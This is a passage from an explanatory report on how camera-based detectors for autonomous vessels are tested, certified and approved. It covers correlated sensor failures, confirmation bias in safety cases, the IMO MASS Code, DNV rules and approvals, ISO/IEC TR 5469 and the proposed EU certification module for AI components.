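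Suppose nobody on the development team thought of paddleboards. The training images contain none, so the detector may not recognize them. The test images come from the same recordings, and the degraded images are copies of the test images. The team chose the simulator's vessels from its own list of object types. The detector could pass all these tests and still miss every paddleboard in the harbour.

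Two tests are independent with respect to a flaw if one failing to reveal it does not make the other more likely to fail. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of failing to reveal a serious flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the flaw involves an object that none of the tests includes, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 20.

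The same two tests can be independent for one flaw and not for another.

| Evidence | Flaws they may share | Flaws that affect only one |
|---|---|---|
| Test set and degraded images | Missing object types, wrong labels, data leakage | Unrealistic fog |
| Test set and simulated scenes | Missing object types, if the same people chose both | Unrealistic light or water |
| Simulated scenes and staged trials | Missing object types, if the trials use only the simulated types | Unrealistic images |
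| Test set and sea trial in one harbour | Backgrounds and craft found only elsewhere | Data leakage |

A developer can make the evidence more independent by taking the list of objects for each test from a different source, such as rescue-service records for one and a shore observer's notes for another. To check whether the tests share a gap, the developer can train a version of the detector on data that contains no kayaks and have another team, which does not know what is missing, run the usual tests. If this version passes a test, that test would probably not reveal a similar gap in the real detector.

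In *Charting the Course*, a paper on assuring the Royal Navy's autonomous vessels, Oliver warns that success in simulations of the Solent, a busy strait in southern England, proves only that a vessel can operate there. Oliver wants developers to vary the location, traffic, weather and sensor performance in their tests, and to present the results as claims, arguments and evidence while there is no settled standard.

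### When sensors fail together

Redundant sensors appear to get round the shortage of trial encounters. If a camera and a radar each miss one boat in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same boat once in 10,000 encounters. To support that figure, the developer would need about 370 failure-free encounters for each sensor, compared with 30,000 if the module were tested as a whole.

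Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined what happens when the misses are related. If each of two sensors fails with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, then for small *p*

P(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

For *p* = 1%, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the rate to two in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.25 raises it to 26 in 10,000.

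The researchers measured correlations between neural networks that classified letters, digits and small photographs. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data reduced it to 0.57 to 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. When each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Special training could reduce the correlation between two letter-reading networks to below 0.3, but it also lowered their average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

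A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so their misses may be less correlated for large ships. For small craft, there is reason to expect them to be more correlated. Suppose 90% of the boats are ships, and each sensor misses 1% of them. The other 10% are kayaks, of which the camera misses 10% and the radar 90%. If the misses are independent within each group, both sensors miss 0.91% of all boats. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 0.19%, because it ignores that kayaks are harder for both sensors to detect. A claim of redundancy therefore needs separate figures for each type of object.

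Measuring the correlation does not save much testing either. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 0.01 would take about 38,000 encounters, more than testing the whole module directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cars.

Some faults affect several sensors at once, whatever object they are detecting. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives two examples: software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, and calibration errors that shift positions while each sensor appears to work normally. On a ferry, a wrong clock setting could cause a mismatch between the camera's and radar's reports of the same boat.

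The formula also assumes a fusion rule that lets either sensor trigger a response alone. If the software needs both to confirm a boat, two sensors that each miss 1% of boats will together miss up to 2%. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the developer can no longer count the second sensor as a backup.

### What a tester's judgement adds

Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) discusses how testers at an organization such as DNV might do this. The paper reviews regulations and earlier research, includes no experiment, and covers navigation software rather than detectors.

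In one testing process, software searches for scenarios in which the system performs badly. A human tester sets up the process, examines the results and runs additional cases based on past accidents, known problem areas and experience. This way the tester learns what the system can do, where it fails and how far to trust it. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers take over some of the responsibility navigators used to have, and that they need better tools and methods to carry it.

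An experienced tester may think of cases that others overlooked, such as a paddleboard, but spot checks cannot replace the statistics. Fifty random checks without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 6%, and hand-picked checks don't give a rate. A tester who has watched hundreds of successful runs may also trust the system more than the evidence justifies. The safety case should therefore record which cases the tester chose, why, and what result would have led to a rejection.

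### Confirmation bias

A developer who sets out to show that a ferry is safe may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism of safety cases for years. According to Hawkins, Leveson also objects that developers often write safety cases after finishing the design and treat them as paperwork.

Much of the debate refers to the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the review as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins cites the review's finding that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Both can be true, because a bad safety case can do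 harm by convincing people that nobody needs to look further.

In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson favored a required process over safety cases, arguing that a company following set steps does not choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, part of the same debate, an engineer saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases and knew of companies that presented the same case under both systems, though this is only one person's experience. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

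Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk is credible but reject the idea that developers always write safety cases at the end. A required process would not entirely remove the problem for a ship's detector, because someone would still have to decide which craft the tests must include, and leaving one out would affect every ship that followed the process.

Supporters of safety cases would instead make searching for counter-evidence part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers usually arrive late, and recommends looking for objections throughout development. It also proposes a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. Hawkins would have developers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges and deal with them before continuing. Independent review would come later.

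For the ferry, the developer could pay an outside team to try to show that the module will miss a boat. The team could borrow paddleboards, choose the worst angle of the sun and search old recordings for near misses. If a serious attempt found nothing, the top claim would be more credible, provided the team had collected its own data. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, but this example does not test whether the method reduces bias.

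## What regulators and classification societies require

The flag state (the country where the ship is registered) or a classification society acting on its behalf decides whether a safety case is good enough. Their main international reference is the MASS Code, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111).

The Code is voluntary, and governments could apply it from 1 July 2026. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO will collect operational data from ships that use it. A mandatory version is expected on 1 January 2032 at the earliest, though the committee accepts that it may have to revisit that date.

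The Code applies to cargo ships, and only where the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. It also does not cover passenger ferries such as the MF Estelle, so the ferry in the earlier examples would need approval under national rules. A national authority could still use the Code's process.

### What the Code requires of perception

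For each function, the Code sets a goal, functional requirements and "expected performances". A ship must comply with COLREG, including its lookout rule. If software or remote operators handle situational awareness, the system should maintain it at an "adequate" level. The system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the current situation and predict how it will develop.

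IMO does not define "adequate" by setting a detection distance, minimum recall or limit on false alarms. The Code also has no specific rule for machine learning, so neural networks come under the same software chapter as handwritten code.

| Topic | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Continuous monitoring, analysis and prediction | Which objects, at what distance, with what miss rate |
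| Risk assessment | The safety expected of a conventional ship; independent safeguards in proportion to the risk | How to measure the safety of a conventional ship |
| Software | A defined operational design domain; testing throughout its life; auditable methods and data sources | How to explain a neural network's output |
| Testing | Simulation, then tests of components, their integration and the whole system | How many encounters, and the pass mark |
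| Records | Logs kept for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations and automated decisions | Whether the logs must include camera images |

The risk assessment has to cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. A developer who uses camera and radar as backups for each other therefore has to consider objects that both may miss, such as a kayak.

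The software chapter is harder to apply to a detector. It calls for software that is "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but nobody can trace through a detector's millions of learned numbers to explain why it gave a kayak a confidence score of 0.4. According to the same paragraph, the purpose is to give the relevant staff an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and which data they used. On that reading, good records of the training data and design decisions could be enough, though a stricter flag state might want more.

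The Code recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials, but states that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". This is sensible, given how badly the simulation of the Eindhoven road junction reproduced the effects of darkness and rain. However, the Code doesn't specify how large a full-scale trial must be, and a small trial proves little about the miss rate.

If a ship keeps only the list of detected objects, an investigator cannot tell whether a missed kayak was visible to the camera. But four cameras like the Estelle's, recording ten frames per second, would produce about 1,700 terabytes of uncompressed images in 30 days. Compression would reduce this greatly, but it could also blur the small, faint objects an investigator most needs to see.

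### From concept to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design.** The developer describes the ship, its functions and its limits in a concept of operations. A first risk assessment identifies the critical functions, and a draft "approval basis" sets out what the ship will have to demonstrate.
2. **Preliminary approval.** The developer submits a fuller risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and software, and a list of rules the ship cannot meet as written. The flag state also has to approve a verification and validation plan for the tests.
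3. **Testing.** The developer sends the flag state each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards. The reports link the results to the plan.
4. **Final approval.** The developer shows that the ship meets the approval basis. A surveyor then inspects the ship and tests its autonomous functions, and the flag state or an organization it recognizes issues a MASS Safety Certificate.
5. **Operation.** Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys check that the ship still complies.

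The second step matters most for perception. By the end of it, the design should be clear enough for the parties to set performance criteria that tests can verify. The Code contains no figures, so the parties would use this step to set a requirement such as confirming 9,999 boats out of 10,000 by a distance of 309 m. The plan also has to cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, which for a camera could include a frozen picture, salt on the lens or a type of boat missing from the training images.

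A ship can start work before final approval if the flag state issues a provisional certificate for a stated area and period. The flag state can do this once the ship's individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The ship then needs extra safeguards, such as operating in a different mode from the one planned for the finished design. For example, a cargo ship could sail with a lookout on board while its developer collects data on the thousands of encounters needed for the statistics.

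After approval, the flag state may require another survey if there is a major modification. The Code's examples include updates that may affect a software system's "compatibility, security and stability", but they do not mention accuracy. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss more kayaks than before, so the developer and the flag state should agree beforehand that retraining counts as a major modification.

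### What approval in principle covers

In November 2026, Singapore's ST Engineering announced that DNV had granted approval in principle to AUTONOMAST, a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. The kit combines medium-range radar with panoramic cameras. Ozberk (2026) reports in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* that the assessment covered navigation and safety functions such as remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault management. DNV judged the design feasible and found no significant technical barriers to building it.

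The assessment did not concern a particular ship, and Ozberk warns against treating it as operational approval for every vessel and mission. Earlier installations of the kit ranged from 15-metre vessels to vehicle-carrying ro-ro ships. These vessels differ greatly in camera height and stopping distance, so a result from one is weak evidence of whether another would detect a kayak in time. ST Engineering's vessels had logged more than 10,000 hours in the Singapore Straits by 2024, but that figure comes without a count of encounters or missed boats.

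ST Engineering calls the approval a world first under DNV's rules for autonomous ships. But a year earlier, Naval Today's *Austal receives DNV’s nod for safety control system* (2025) reported that DNV had granted approval in principle to a controller that links a vessel's machinery to its navigation software. The claim may still be true of complete autonomy kits.

Several later decisions separate such an approval from a working ship.

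| Decision | What it covers | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | A design or concept | That the finished system works |
| Type approval | A product for use on many ships | That it works as installed on this ship, in these waters |
| Provisional MASS certificate | One ship, for a limited area and period | That the ship passes its full-scale tests |
| MASS Safety Certificate | One ship and its installed systems, within stated limits | That it remains safe after changes |

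The intervals between approval stages can be long. Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, received a design verification report from DNV in September 2023 for HiNAS, which helps navigators avoid collisions. According to DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024), the test phase leading to type approval began about a year later. A system that replaces the lookout needs stronger evidence than HiNAS, which only advises a navigator who can still look out of the window.

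### What counts as evidence about a learned component

DNV's rules for whole vessels, called AROS (Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships), have been available since January 2025. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* explains that they classify each function by how much the software does, from decision support to full autonomy, and by whether control is on board, ashore or shared. The rules grew out of an older guideline, DNV-CG-0264. A standards catalogue lists the guideline's 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, as current, but Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* reported that an updated edition was out for consultation in 2024. Applicants should therefore confirm which edition applies.

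If a ship's concept conflicts with existing regulations, DNV can review it for the flag state in a process called concept qualification. DNV's *Autoremote vessels* lists the evidence for this review: the concept of operations, the safety, design and maintenance philosophies, the plans for verification and validation, and test reports. A separate system qualification examines the technologies on board, which would include a camera detector.

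DNV-RP-0671, the DNV recommended practice mentioned earlier, covers the AI itself and calls for continuous assurance. The September 2023 edition is still listed as the latest, and DNV still cited it in a 2026 position paper. Like AMLAS, the practice links claims to evidence. DNV's *AssuranceOps building confidence in evolving AI* gives test results, simulated scenarios, robustness checks, monitoring logs and risk analysis as examples of that evidence.

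DNV-RP-0671 refers to DNV-RP-0665, a practice for machine learning applications. According to GlobalSpec's standards catalogue, RP-0665 draws on further DNV practices for sensor systems, data quality and digital twins (virtual copies of equipment). Evidence about one camera detector could therefore involve five or six documents.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, takes a different approach. It extends IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics that demands more evidence as the risk rises. IEC 61508 was written mainly for systems with predictable behaviour, so the technical report adds methods for AI. How much rigour it expects depends partly on two ratings. The usage level describes what the AI does:

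- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of such a system but cannot make decisions automatically.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

The technology class describes how well existing methods can assure the AI. Developers can assure Class 1 software, such as a fixed set of rules, with existing safety standards. Class 2 software needs additional methods, which the technical report helps to identify. For Class 3 software, such as a controller that keeps learning at sea, no known methods would reduce the risk enough.

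Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) apply these ratings in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* to a hypothetical collision avoidance system that detects objects with cameras and a deep neural network. Its usage level is A1 with full autonomy. They put it in Class 2 because the network does not learn during operation and radar provides a backup. Radar often misses kayaks and swimmers, so the second reason is weaker for them. An assessor could reasonably ask for a different backup or stricter limits on where the ship may sail.

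Barker and colleagues work out what the developer would have to specify for one property of the network, including the amount of data, the object classes, the weather, the locations and the backgrounds. The developer also needs written labelling rules, a minimum number of annotators and independent checks on a random sample of labels. The example gives no figures for any of these. The list would help find gaps, such as a dataset with no kayaks, but two developers could both complete it with very different amounts of evidence.

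| Document | Status | Main evidence about a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Voluntary IMO code | Auditable data sources and methods; tests under an approved plan |
| AROS and DNV-CG-0264 | Class rules and guideline | Test plans and reports for the ship and its new technologies |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Recommended practice | Claims linked to tests, simulations, robustness checks and logs |
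| DNV-RP-0665 | Recommended practice | Draws on separate practices for sensors, data quality and digital twins |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, not a formal standard | Specified data and labelling, with methods that depend on usage level and technology class |

Barker and colleagues suggest moving gradually from one usage level to the next. A ship would start at A2, with a person authorizing each decision, and move to A1 as evidence accumulates. This approach fits well with the Code's provisional certificates. Because the first stage's evidence comes from a ship with a human backup, the developer has to record what the module missed as well as how the voyages ended.

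### How much of equipment certification fits AI

A lifeboat or radar sold for ships in the European Union must pass a conformity assessment under the Marine Equipment Directive. The assessment consists of modules, which the manufacturer combines according to how it makes the product. In their VerifAI study, Koch, Stach and colleagues examined whether the same procedure could certify AI products.

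| Existing module | What it checks |
|---|---|
| B | The design, using a sample of the product |
| D | The quality system for production |
| E | The quality system for the finished product |
| F | Individual products or a statistical sample from each batch |
| G | A product made singly or in small numbers |

The researchers concluded that none of these modules had test methods suitable for assessing a trained component. The EU's list of marine equipment in force at the time also had no category or test standard for AI. The researchers proposed keeping the overall procedure and the existing modules, and adding a new Module K for the AI parts. Existing standards for a product's other features, such as the format of the data it sends to the bridge, would still apply.

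The conclusion seems too broad for modules D, E and F. These modules largely involve checking that each unit matches an approved design, and a manufacturer can copy a frozen network exactly. If the network had been approved under Module K, the existing checks could probably confirm that every unit contained the right copy. The gap is clearest in modules B and G, which involve assessing the design itself.

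Under Module K, the auditor checks whether the network works and leaves how it works to the manufacturer, a narrower aim than the explainability in the MASS Code. The manufacturer divides the product into components and states the operational design domain, metrics and pass marks for each one. The auditor then obtains test data that the manufacturer has not used, runs each component on it and specifies what would trigger a new audit, such as a new camera. If the manufacturer extends a ship detector to detect buoys, the auditor has to test the new network on ships again as well as on buoys.

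Independent test data are the best part of the proposal, because they make it much harder for a product to pass because of data leakage. Some other details are weaker. In a worked example, the auditor tests an invented camera product that reports the direction of other ships in clear daylight. The product passes if it finds 95% of the ships in the test data and mistakes no more than 5% of other objects for ships. A product that misses one ship in 20 could pass, and the example doesn't connect that figure to any safety goal. Under the proposal, manufacturers suggest their own pass marks for the auditor to review, which must be at least as strict as any existing standard.

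Koch and colleagues also recommend that auditors generate test images artificially or modify real ones. They assume that modified images make a better test than purely real or purely artificial ones, but the research they cite is about training. Images that are good for training can make a poor test, as the SimuShips experiment showed. An auditor who used only generated images would first need real recordings to validate them.

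The study reflects research up to August 2022, when the EU AI Act was still a draft. It presents the researchers' views, not those of the German maritime agency that took part, and covers only networks that do not change after approval.

### Goals or fixed tests

The MASS Code and DNV's rules are goal-based. They state what a ship must achieve, and the developer proposes how to show it. DNV argues that no single approach could fit every vessel, since an autonomous ship may be a container ship on international routes or a harbour tug. For example, a rule that every ship must detect a small boat at 500 m would be unnecessarily strict for some ships and unsafe for others. Two vessels approaching head-on from that distance at 5 knots each would meet in 97 seconds. At 20 knots each, they would meet in 24 seconds, which may be too little time for a large ship to turn.

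This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to compare two approvals. In a conference abstract on the AROS rules, Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, write that early projects relied on case-by-case qualification, which led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and a lot of extra engineering work. They present AROS as a partial remedy because projects can reuse technologies that have already qualified, but they say the industry still needs more detailed numerical performance measures and more standardized tests.

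Koch and colleagues go further by proposing that audit authorities agree on international standards for measures and pass marks, and build a shared database of operational design domains. Auditors could then compare products intended for the same conditions, and manufacturers would know in advance what they had to achieve. But developers tune their systems to any test they can repeat, as the entrants in the thermal-image contest did, so an authority would have to keep its test images secret and replace them regularly.

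The two positions can be reconciled, because a rule can standardize how detection is measured while letting the required result vary by ship. IMO's night vision standard already specifies a test target and viewing conditions. An equivalent for neural networks could define a standard kayak, swimmer and unlit boat, and require developers to report the distance at which the module confirms 90% of each target type by day, at night and in fog. Each flag state would then compare those distances with the distance a particular ship needs to stop or turn. DNV's 55 traffic situations already provide a common test of this kind for collision avoidance software, but not for detectors.
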